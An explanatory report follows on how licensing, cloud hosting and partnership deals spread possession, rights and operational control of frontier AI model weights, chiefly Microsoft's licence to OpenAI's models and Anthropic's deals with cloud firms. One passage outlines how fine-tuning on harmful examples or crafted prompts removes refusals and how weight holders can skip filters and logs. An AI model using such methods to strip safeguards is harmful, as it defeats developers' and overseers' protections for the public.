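# How licensing and partnership deals spread control of frontier AI model weights across firms

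## What model weights are and what it means to control them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. For frontier models, the most capable at a given time, the firm that trained the model (its developer) is often not the only firm involved. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models, Amazon runs Anthropic's Claude models in its own cloud, and the US Department of War has used versions of Claude that Anthropic cannot access. Such deals give several parties copies of the weights or rights over them. People often call this "control", although a party with a copy or rights may not be able to restrict, repair or withdraw the model.

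### Training, weights and copies

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are made up of layers of simple processing units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before and passes one on. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where f is a fixed function and the w's and b are adjustable. The adjustable numbers across all the units are the weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are noise. The training program feeds the network examples, measures its errors and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces them, then repeats this an enormous number of times.

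The repetition makes training expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, the main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A model's weights are stored as a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a ten-gigabit network link in under half an hour. The copy is exact and works as well as the original. RAND, the US policy research institute, described weights in 2024 as the crown jewels of an AI organisation because they condense its spending on data, algorithms and computing power into something a thief could carry off. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed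 with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, then responsible for information security at Anthropic, said he probably spent almost half of his time thinking about protecting "that one file".

Running a copy of the weights also costs money. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that a data-centre server loads the weights into its chips' memory when the service starts, reads them again for every step of every answer, and never changes them. One loaded copy can serve millions of requests, and a busy service keeps many identical copies loaded in many places. A large model therefore needs data-centre hardware, and serving it to the public takes a lot of that hardware. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which can be sent takedown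 requests. But a competitor with someone else's weights could rent the hardware and would not have to pay for training, so it could serve the model, as *CloakLM* puts it, "at negligible marginal cost".

### What a copy gives its holder

Only some of a developer's protections for a commercial model are in the weights. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, lists three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs separate safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has customers agree to a usage policy.

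Of the safeguards a developer can use, which include training, filters, logs and account bans, only the training is built into the weights file. A filter that screens questions and answers is a separate program that runs beside the model, the server's operator decides whether to keep logs, and a ban only closes an account. Someone who runs a copy on their own machines can leave out the filter, keep private logs or none, and use the model without an account, and the developer sees none of this.

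Trained-in safeguards are only slightly harder to remove. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. A hospital might use it to adapt a general model to radiological images. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several experiments in which researchers did this. Users who have access only through an interface can also get round safeguards with cleverly worded prompts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, explains that this is a lesser problem because a manipulative prompt produces bad behaviour only for a while, whereas someone with the weights can make a permanently unrestricted version and pass it on. The developer of a hosted model can also fix a weakness for all users at once, but cannot fix a copy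 that somebody else runs.

Fine-tuning removes a model's reluctance more easily than it supplies missing knowledge, so a developer can limit what fine-tuning brings out by filtering dangerous material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a result in which such filtering was ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. OpenAI reported that versions of its downloadable gpt-oss models that were deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This is more reassuring about those models than about frontier models, whose commercial value lies in how much they have learned.

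A rival can also obtain much of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one, and a DeepSeek model whose fine-tuning on such outputs reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the far larger cost of its original training. Because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it spreads existing frontier abilities rather than advancing them. A developer that keeps its weights secret therefore only partly protects the model's abilities from being copied.

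Most of this literature is about thieves and anonymous downloaders. A cloud company with a signed contract can technically do anything with its copy that a thief could, but it also has a reputation and customers to lose, and assets that a court can seize. Whether those restraints are enough depends on contracts and incentives rather than on the technology.

### Possession, legal right and operational control

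"Control" of a model can mean at least three things. Possession is having a copy of the weights, and any party that has one, including the developer, is a holder. A legal right is permission, normally under a contract, to use the weights or the methods behind them. A firm with such permission is a licensee whether or not it has a copy. Operational control is the power to decide who uses a running model, with which safeguards, and when to switch it off. A developer that serves its own model from its own data centre has all three, but deals between firms separate them, so a firm may have one without the others.

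Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS is the host, so copies of the weights run on its machines. It keeps them in accounts that the developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS's own staff also have no authorised access, at least on the newer system described in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. Operators cannot sign in to the underlying computers, which lack the usual remote-login tools and accept only signed software updates. A host can therefore possess a copy that its employees may not inspect. However, the design exists to protect customers' prompts, and AWS presents it as its own engineering decision. This is a weaker restriction than a contractual ban on examining the weights, because AWS could remove it.

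When a customer fine-tunes a model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS makes a "private copy" for that customer's use. The customer gains a right to run that set of weights and can do so without having the file.

Anthropic's work for the Department of War shows that a developer can have legal rights over a model's use without operational control. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it has supplied it to the department or one of its main contractors. Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts. To change the model, it must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they put it into use. Anthropic's usage policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court called this "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has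 no technical means to enforce. If the department had broken the policy, Anthropic would have had a legal claim, but it might not have learned of the breach.

### The range of arrangements

Deals between developers and other firms range from access to the model alone to unrestricted use of its weights. The table ranks them by how much the other firm receives.

| Arrangement | Who has a copy | Who runs the model | What the developer can still do on its own |
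|---|---|---|---|
| Access over an interface | The developer | The developer | Filter, log, ban users, switch off |
| Developer-run serving on rented machines | The developer, on a host's hardware | The developer | The same, while the host keeps the machines available |
| Serving run by a cloud firm | The developer and the cloud firm | The cloud firm | Withhold later models, enforce the contract |
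| Weights licensed into a customer's own cloud account | The developer and the customer | The customer | Withhold later models, enforce the contract |
| Broad licence to use and modify | The developer and the licensee | Each runs its own | Enforce whatever terms the licence contains |
| Public release | Anyone who downloads it | Anyone with the hardware | Publish a newer version, ask websites to remove copies |

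These are types, and a real agreement can combine several of them.

Most businesses buy access to a model through an interface. Their software sends a request to the developer's servers and gets an answer back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model this way but keep the altered weights themselves. Customers receive only outputs, which allow distillation but otherwise do little to help them copy the model.

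When a developer rents machines, according to Jain and colleagues, it usually keeps control of the software, while the cloud firm owns the servers and the connections between the chips. The developer therefore keeps operational control, but its weights sit in the memory of the cloud firm's hardware. Whether the cloud firm counts as a holder depends on whether it could read them there. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using hardware that encrypts data on its way between the processors and blocks unauthorised reading of their memory, but Jain and colleagues point out that weights in the AI chips' own memory stay unencrypted. The cloud firm does not choose the model's users, but it can also withdraw the machines. SpaceX's share prospectus, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), discloses that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029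 for computing capacity at the Colossus sites, and that either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

The sharpest change in the range comes next, when a cloud firm runs the model itself. On Bedrock, AWS looks for misuse of Claude and of OpenAI's models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that the company may suspend customers who break its terms or fail to answer its questions. The developer's rules may still be in force, but AWS now applies them.

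There is less evidence about weights licensed into a customer's own cloud account. Poolside, which develops AI for programming, documents installations on Amazon's cloud that run models on chips in the deployment's own cluster, but its models are not at the frontier. The closest frontier example is the Department of War's use of Claude, although contractors and cloud providers act as intermediaries between the department and Anthropic. When a customer runs the model in its own account, the customer is best placed to observe the conduct that the usage policy restricts, which is its own.

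A broad licence also lets the licensee change the weights. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is the leading example. Once a licensee fine-tunes its copy, the two firms hold different models, and a safety test of one is no longer reliable evidence about the other. A fix to the developer's version doesn't reach the licensee's until the licensee adopts it.

Public release, which makes a model open-weight, serves here only as a comparison. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up operational control over every copy but its own. In February 2026, Amazon added six such models from other developers to Bedrock, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). Websites that distribute a model can take it down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already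 saved. Each private deal, by contrast, has a known counterparty that signed an agreement, so a developer can at least list its counterparties.

Discussions of openness tend to leave out private deals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a seven-level scale of access, from models that no outsider can use to models that come with their code and data. The scale goes straight from fine-tuning through an interface to weights that anyone can download. It has no level for a cloud firm that serves a closed model or a licensee with its own copy, even though a "closed" model may be running on several companies' machines.

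Those arrangements in the middle raise three questions that have to be answered from the evidence. The first is containment, or whether each additional holder makes it materially more likely that the weights will reach someone whom no party to the deal authorised. The second is responsibility, or which firm can notice and stop misuse of a model that a host or licensee runs, and which firm answers for the harm. The third is enforceability, or whether a developer can keep its safety commitments (its published undertakings about how it will secure, test, restrict or delay its models) for copies that another firm runs.

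## The Microsoft licence to OpenAI's models, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is the best documented example of a broad licence. In 2019 the two companies planned for Microsoft to sell some of OpenAI's technology, but only if it fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that rivals people across most kinds of work. By October 2025 the licence also covered models made after AGI, and it runs through 2032. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the companies' short announcements. One contract, the 36-page agreement of 2019, is public. It came out as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

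### The early licences, 2019 to 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that it needed a lot of capital for computing, and that building a product to pay for it would have changed the company's focus. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft Azure became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder who wrote the announcement, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". On that account, OpenAI could decide case by case what Microsoft received, and AGI itself was outside the deal.

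Microsoft had wanted OpenAI to be more than a customer for its data centres. Before the investment, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained in an internal email that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable chips. GeekWire found the remark among the court exhibits.

The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman's announcement described it as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. The two definitions do not match, because a system might do most paid work better than people without being a world expert in anything. This is one of the few points on which outsiders can compare an announcement with the contract behind it.

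In September 2020 the companies announced a licence for GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and was then the largest language model in the world. Microsoft (2020) described the licence as exclusive, but OpenAI (2020) said that customers could still use GPT-3 through OpenAI's own interface, or API. "Exclusive" therefore meant that no third firm would get the same rights.

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI mentioned the weights. When Gizmodo asked what the licence covered, a Microsoft spokesperson said it gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". With only the code, Microsoft would have had to pay to train the model again. But Microsoft very probably got the weights too, because it planned to build GPT-3 into its own products, and OpenAI had trained the model on Azure and served it from there.

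By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). California Insider reported from the trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion, which would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025. These disclosures do not show how the 2023 extension changed the licence. In his complaint, published as HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, Musk disputed whether the exclusive licence was valid and, if it was, whether it covered GPT-4 and later models. A licence limited to pre-AGI technology excludes any model that counts as AGI, so the definition of AGI could determine who had rights to the most capable weights.

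The clearest public claim about Microsoft's position came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and much of the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023) that customers would have no reason to worry if OpenAI "disappeared tomorrow". He said Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", not only the right to serve existing products, as well as the people, computing power and data. He described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", because its engineers tuned the low-level software and built the tools and infrastructure that OpenAI used.

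Nadella was reassuring customers in a crisis and had good reason to make Microsoft's rights sound complete. But Microsoft would have needed GPT-4's weights to keep serving the model without OpenAI. His remark is therefore good evidence that Microsoft had copies of the models it was then selling, or could get them without OpenAI's help, but weaker evidence about models still in development. If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would have been the only firm left that could repair the models it was selling or switch them off.

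### The October 2025 terms

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement as OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the business after the change. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published the same summary of the terms. Microsoft also "furnished" the summary to the US securities regulator rather than filing it, according to its *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2025), so the company avoids the liability that US securities law attaches to filed documents. The summary is still the most detailed public account of the licence.

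Under the agreement, Microsoft's rights to "models and products" run through 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research last until an independent expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever comes first.

Whether the weights count as research IP depends on how the companies define the term. (IP is intellectual property, meaning legal rights over such things as software and secret methods.) They define research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and they include models "intended for internal deployment or research only". Beyond that, research IP excludes model architecture (the design of the network), model weights, code for inference and fine-tuning, and IP related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft keeps its rights to all the excluded items.

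| What Microsoft has rights to | Research IP? | How long the rights last |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture of released models | No | Through 2032 |
| Code for inference and fine-tuning | No | Through 2032 |
| Confidential development methods | Yes | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 |
| Models for internal use or research only | Yes | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 |
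| OpenAI's consumer hardware | Outside the licence | No rights |

The 2032 end date for weights and code is an inference. In their summary, the companies wrote only that Microsoft "retains" these rights and gave no separate end date. A right to a model would be of little use without its weights, so the weights most naturally fall under the right to models and products. In notes on the deal, Glenn Lockwood also found the line between research and non-research IP unclear.

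With a model's weights, architecture, and inference and fine-tuning code, a firm can run the model, change it and build products on it without further help from the developer, but it still lacks the methods for developing the next model. If OpenAI declared AGI in 2028 and the panel agreed, the October terms would immediately end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods and internal models. Microsoft could still run and modify every released model for at least four more years, and it would get rights to new ones, subject to the guardrails.

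The treatment of internal models favours Microsoft first and OpenAI later. Until 2030, or until AGI if that comes sooner, Microsoft has rights even to models that OpenAI has never offered to customers. These could be more capable than anything on sale, and OpenAI may not yet have run its pre-release checks on them. Once those rights end, OpenAI could keep a model's weights outside the licence by not releasing it. A model presumably stops being research IP when OpenAI turns it into a product, but the summary has no rule for this. It also does not cover the case in which OpenAI keeps a large model for its own use and sells a smaller one distilled from it.

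OpenAI's board previously had sole power to declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The panel must now verify any declaration, but OpenAI still has to make it first. The summary does not cover who appoints the panel or what evidence it would see.

The guardrails clause is the summary's only explicit safety condition on Microsoft's rights, and as written it applies to models made after AGI. There is no published equivalent for the models Microsoft uses now. "Guardrails" might mean features of the model itself or limits on how Microsoft stores and uses the weights. OpenAI's 2025 agreement to license post-AGI models was still a large change from its 2019 plan to license only pre-AGI technology.

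### Microsoft's right to build AGI

Under the October agreement, Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". The word "now" implies that earlier terms restricted this. The one remaining limit is that if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared it, the resulting models "will be subject to compute thresholds".

Microsoft and OpenAI gave no figures for the thresholds, saying only that they were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time. They also did not say what happens when a model crosses one. The threshold probably limits training, though crossing it could instead trigger a payment or a new negotiation. Either way, Microsoft could have used OpenAI's IP to train a model as large as any leading model of October 2025 without reaching the threshold.

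Models that Microsoft develops without OpenAI's IP face no threshold. It could be hard to tell which models qualify, because engineers who have spent years with OpenAI's methods cannot unlearn them. Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft was presenting its own frontier models by June 2026. By then the licence had helped support a competitor to OpenAI, though how much OpenAI's technology contributed to those models is not public.

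Microsoft builds on OpenAI's technology as well as reselling its models. Nadella told investors on an April 2026 earnings call that the company was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower its costs (Microsoft, 2026). His examples included a multi-step search feature in Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a research tool that adjusts its reasoning to the complexity of the request. Engineers could build both features in software around a model, so the examples do not show that Microsoft has altered any weights.

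### The April 2026 amendment

The exclusive licence came under strain in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI and distribute one of its products. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their own terms had not changed. Microsoft kept its "exclusive license and access to intellectual property across OpenAI models and products". Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" API calls, which are each handled independently of earlier ones. Any such calls made through Amazon would still run on Azure. Under these terms, another firm could help sell a model without receiving a copy of it.

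Two months later, on April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would become non-exclusive but still run through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may now serve all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own through 2030, up to a cap. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) put that share at 20 percent. Two days after the announcement, Nadella told investors that Microsoft had a royalty-free frontier model until 2032 and said "we fully plan to exploit it".

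The amendment the companies announced in April appears to be the latest. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported a further revision on July 28, but the loss of exclusivity described there is the April change.

#### How many firms can now hold the weights

While the licence was exclusive, only OpenAI and Microsoft could have broad rights to OpenAI's closed models. PPC Land pointed out that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other firms without breaching its agreement with Microsoft. That agreement sets no published limit on how many firms can receive copies of the weights. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* named Amazon, Google and Oracle as cloud firms that could now offer the models directly. If all three ran their own copies, five firms would hold the weights, including OpenAI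 and Microsoft.

The real number could be lower, because a cloud firm can sell a model without having a copy of it. OpenAI might run the model itself on the cloud firm's machines, or the seller might pass requests to Azure, as in the February arrangement. Exclusivity also never kept the weights entirely on Microsoft's hardware. Foley (2026) recalled in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had arranged in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. The October terms let OpenAI offer its API to US national security customers on any cloud. Exclusivity protected Microsoft's sales and limited the number of copies only as a side effect.

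The number of firms holding a model matters, and so does what each new holder may do with its copy. OpenAI could allow a cloud firm only to serve a model. It could also give another firm a licence like Microsoft's, with rights to the fine-tuning code and permission to build on the model, which would create another separately modified version to test and repair. A non-exclusive licence permits either arrangement. The April announcement mentions only the sale of OpenAI's products through other clouds.

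#### What became of the AGI panel and the guardrails

In the announcement of the amendment, the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" applies only to OpenAI's revenue-share payments. Several reports nevertheless said that the amendment had removed the AGI clause altogether, and Foley inferred this from that phrase. The Next Web reported that the companies had removed the clause "entirely", although its article also wrongly described Microsoft as the party that decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

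Willison compared the successive wordings. In February the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. In April they did not mention AGI. The effect differs from one term of the agreement to another.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive IP rights and Azure's exclusive right to the API | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever the technology's progress |
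| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Through 2032, with no mention of post-AGI models or guardrails |
| Rights to research | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's IP | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

AGI therefore no longer affects the payments or the exclusivity, which has already ended. The panel may still have a purpose, because the October terms also let it end Microsoft's research rights before 2030. An amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change, which suggests that the panel and the guardrails clause both survive. But the companies described the new agreement as a simplification, and they could have deleted either clause without mentioning it in a short announcement. The public record does not show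 whether they did, and The Next Web's "entirely" goes further than what the companies said.

For safety, it matters more whether the guardrails clause remains than whether the panel does. If the clause is gone, Microsoft has a licence to every model OpenAI releases through 2032, however capable, with no published safety condition.

The definition of AGI that the panel would apply is also uncertain. In February the companies wrote that the contractual definition "remains the same", but they did not quote it, and they may have changed the 2019 wording in an earlier agreement.

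### What the announcements leave out

None of the announcements confirms that Microsoft has a copy of every OpenAI model. Copies of the models it sells through Azure must run on its machines. For models still in development, the public evidence shows only that Microsoft has a right of access. "Access" could mean that OpenAI hands over the files as soon as training ends, that it delivers them on request, or that Microsoft's engineers may use them on OpenAI's own systems. These differences mattered less when Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud, because the files were in Microsoft's data centres anyway. OpenAI now has other computing capacity, including the Stargate data-centre programme, so a new model might reach Microsoft only when OpenAI delivers it. In that case, OpenAI could hold back a model it considered unsafe, at least until Microsoft enforced its rights.

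The companies also do not say who judges whether guardrails are "appropriate". If OpenAI decides, it can withhold a post-AGI model until Microsoft's precautions satisfy it, but if Microsoft decides, the clause adds little to what Microsoft would have chosen anyway. The expert panel's only published task is to verify AGI, not to assess guardrails. Without an agreed judge, a dispute could end up in court, perhaps after Microsoft already had the weights.

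The announcements also leave open what happens to Microsoft's copies after 2032. Software licences often require the licensee to delete its copies when the licence expires, and this one may too, but OpenAI could not confirm that Microsoft had erased every backup. Models that Microsoft has derived from OpenAI's are a harder problem. A fine-tuned version is still largely OpenAI's work, but a model distilled from OpenAI's outputs contains none of its weights. The published terms do not cover whether Microsoft could keep using either. This may hardly matter for a model released in 2026, which will probably have little commercial value by 2033. But a model released in late 2032 would be almost new when the licence ended, and Microsoft might already have built products that depend on it.

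## What other contracts and filings transfer

Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's models are unusually broad. Most deals between AI developers and other firms transfer less. They include some mix of a copy of the weights, a right to modify or distil the model, technical information about how the developer made it, and money or computing capacity. The price of a deal is a poor guide to what it transfers, since a firm can own billions of dollars' worth of a developer's shares without any right to its models, and can have a copy running in its data centre without owning any shares.

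### Shares and votes in Anthropic

Anthropic applied on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public, and its filing is the main primary source on its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main owners of its Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. If a partner sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become voting shares. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the amended prospectus with the partners' own filings. Amazon and Google both hold Class N shares, and their stakes may not exceed 12 percent and 14.99 percent, respectively.

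Ordinary voting shares would give a partner little more power. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder questions, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. Amazon and Google therefore cannot use their shares to make Anthropic hand over a model.

Amazon valued its investment in Anthropic, which includes convertible notes as well as shares, at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026. It had invested about $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Most of that value comes from a rise in Anthropic's valuation, which gives Amazon no further rights over Claude. But the rise gives Amazon a reason to guard the copies of Claude on its machines, because a theft that let other firms sell Claude cheaply would reduce the investment's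 value.

Investors can also gain influence by attaching conditions to their money. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) examined the contracts attached to the filing and found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity Amazon delivers. Revenue targets give Anthropic a reason to sell Claude as widely as possible, including through other firms' clouds, though they don't give Google a copy of the model weights.

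### Computing capacity

Far more money flows from Anthropic to the cloud firms than the other way. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the cloud firms deliver it.

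When an AI developer rents computing capacity, its model weights are stored on the cloud firm's hardware, though the rental gives the cloud firm no right to use them. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would get up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon for "training and deploying Claude". It said it was already using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for both. The weights of a model trained on those chips are in Amazon's data centres during training, before Anthropic has completed its safety tests.

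A developer's choice of chip can determine whose data centre holds its model weights. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, reports that Amazon did not sell its AI chips or supply them to data centres run by other companies. A developer that built its software around Trainium, an Amazon AI chip, therefore had to keep its models in Amazon's cloud or rewrite the software. Under the Broadcom agreement in Anthropic's filing, by contrast, an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, a chip company, and pays the rent with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to repay later with interest. This makes Broadcom a lender and a lessor, and neither role requires it to run the machines.

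SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, rents capacity at its Colossus sites to Anthropic. The contract puts Claude on a competitor's hardware, as Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft do. SpaceX has a strong commercial reason not to try to read the weights, because it would risk losing the contract's income if Anthropic caught it. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the contract's yearly value equals 63 percent of SpaceX's revenue.

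### Claude in other firms' clouds

Under a distribution deal, the cloud firm also sells access to the model or serves it to customers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude on Bedrock, so customers accept Anthropic's terms. An older copy of those terms describes Bedrock as an environment "hosted and managed by Amazon Web Services". The customer therefore has a contract with Anthropic for a model that runs on AWS's machines.

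Distribution can also create modified copies, such as the private versions that Bedrock keeps for customers who fine-tune a model. Amazon and Anthropic promised Bedrock customers this option for Claude in their 2023 partnership announcement on Business Wire. The promise does not establish that Amazon may fine-tune Claude for its own use.

Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, EconoTimes reported from the filing. This reliance makes a threat to withhold its next model from a host with careless security less believable. But the 48 percent covers several clouds, so Anthropic would lose only part of that revenue by leaving one of them.

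#### The contracts Anthropic did not file

The terms on which Amazon, Google or Microsoft must guard Claude's weights would normally be in a hosting or distribution agreement. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October includes no such agreement. It lists five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, along with share plans, two office leases, a credit agreement, the chip lease and a scheme for matching employees' donations. Investors can therefore look up the interest on Broadcom's notes, which is 9 percent and rises to 13 percent during a breach, but not whether Amazon must report a suspected theft of weights to Anthropic or delete its copies when the deal ends.

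US securities rules probably explain this. A company generally does not have to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless the business substantially depends on them. Anthropic may regard its hosting contracts as ordinary business, but someone could argue that it substantially depends on them because so much of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces.

Filing the agreements might not have helped much. Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial contracts it did file, including chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity units tied to Amazon's. The rule it cited lets a company omit information that it treats as confidential and that is not material to investors. A company could also have good reason to omit security terms, since a detailed list of defences would help an attacker. A redaction is therefore not evidence that a host's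 duties are strict or lax. In an online exchange with Habryka, a critic of Anthropic's security, someone replying on the company's behalf said that its protections extend to cloud hosts but declined to discuss specific partnerships.

Outsiders cannot reliably count the hosts either. Cape Fear Advisors identified eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, counting a firm twice if it both invests and supplies. The two sides named each other in only four. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, disclosed a commitment from Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion over seven years, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed its deal only in press releases and an investor presentation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, refers in its filings to "a private company".

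The filings are meant to inform shareholders, so a supplier tends to name Anthropic when the contract is large relative to the supplier's own revenue. This doesn't depend on whether the supplier's machines hold Claude's weights. A small contract with a very large firm could put a complete copy of the weights in a new location without ever appearing in a filing.

### What the FTC found in private documents

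In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their agreements, including contracts the public cannot read, along with internal analyses and records of how they influenced one another. The orders covered three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The companies supplied information through September 2024, and the FTC's staff published their findings in January 2025.

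To protect trade secrets, the staff combined or anonymised their findings and blacked out some passages. Many findings therefore concern "at least one" partnership without naming it. The staff did not reach a view on whether any company had broken the law.

The staff described AI models, training methods and source code as a developer's core technologies. They found that "multiple partnerships", which they did not identify, gave cloud firms access to some of these technologies, in certain cases with rights to test or commercialise them. OpenAI was the developer in only one of the three partnerships, so at least one of Amazon and Google must have had access to some of Anthropic's core technology by September 2024.

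The finding rules out the view that only Microsoft got technology from its partner, while Amazon and Google got just shares and a large customer. It does not mean that Amazon or Google could use Claude's weights however they liked. The staff did not list weights separately, and "access" to a model might mean only that Amazon ran Claude for Bedrock's customers.

#### Methods and people

The documents gave cloud firms direct access to model specifications, development methods, and testing and deployment processes. Early in one partnership, a cloud firm listed sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights" as a possible collaboration. An insight that makes pretraining, the main phase of training, cheaper can be worth more to a competing developer than one model's weights, which go out of date.

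Employees carried much of this information between firms. In at least one partnership, employees of one firm could join teams at the other and spend most of their time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property.

All three cloud firms were developing their own models, so they could use what they learned. One described its partnership internally as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Another document cited the risk of cloud firms "cloning" their partners' research. These remarks show that the firms had a motive and an opportunity to borrow their partners' methods, but the staff did not trace any particular model to borrowed methods.

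#### Training on a partner's outputs

At least one cloud firm had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to use those outputs to train its own models. It expected this to "accelerate our development efforts". Training on the outputs in this way would be distillation, or something close to it.

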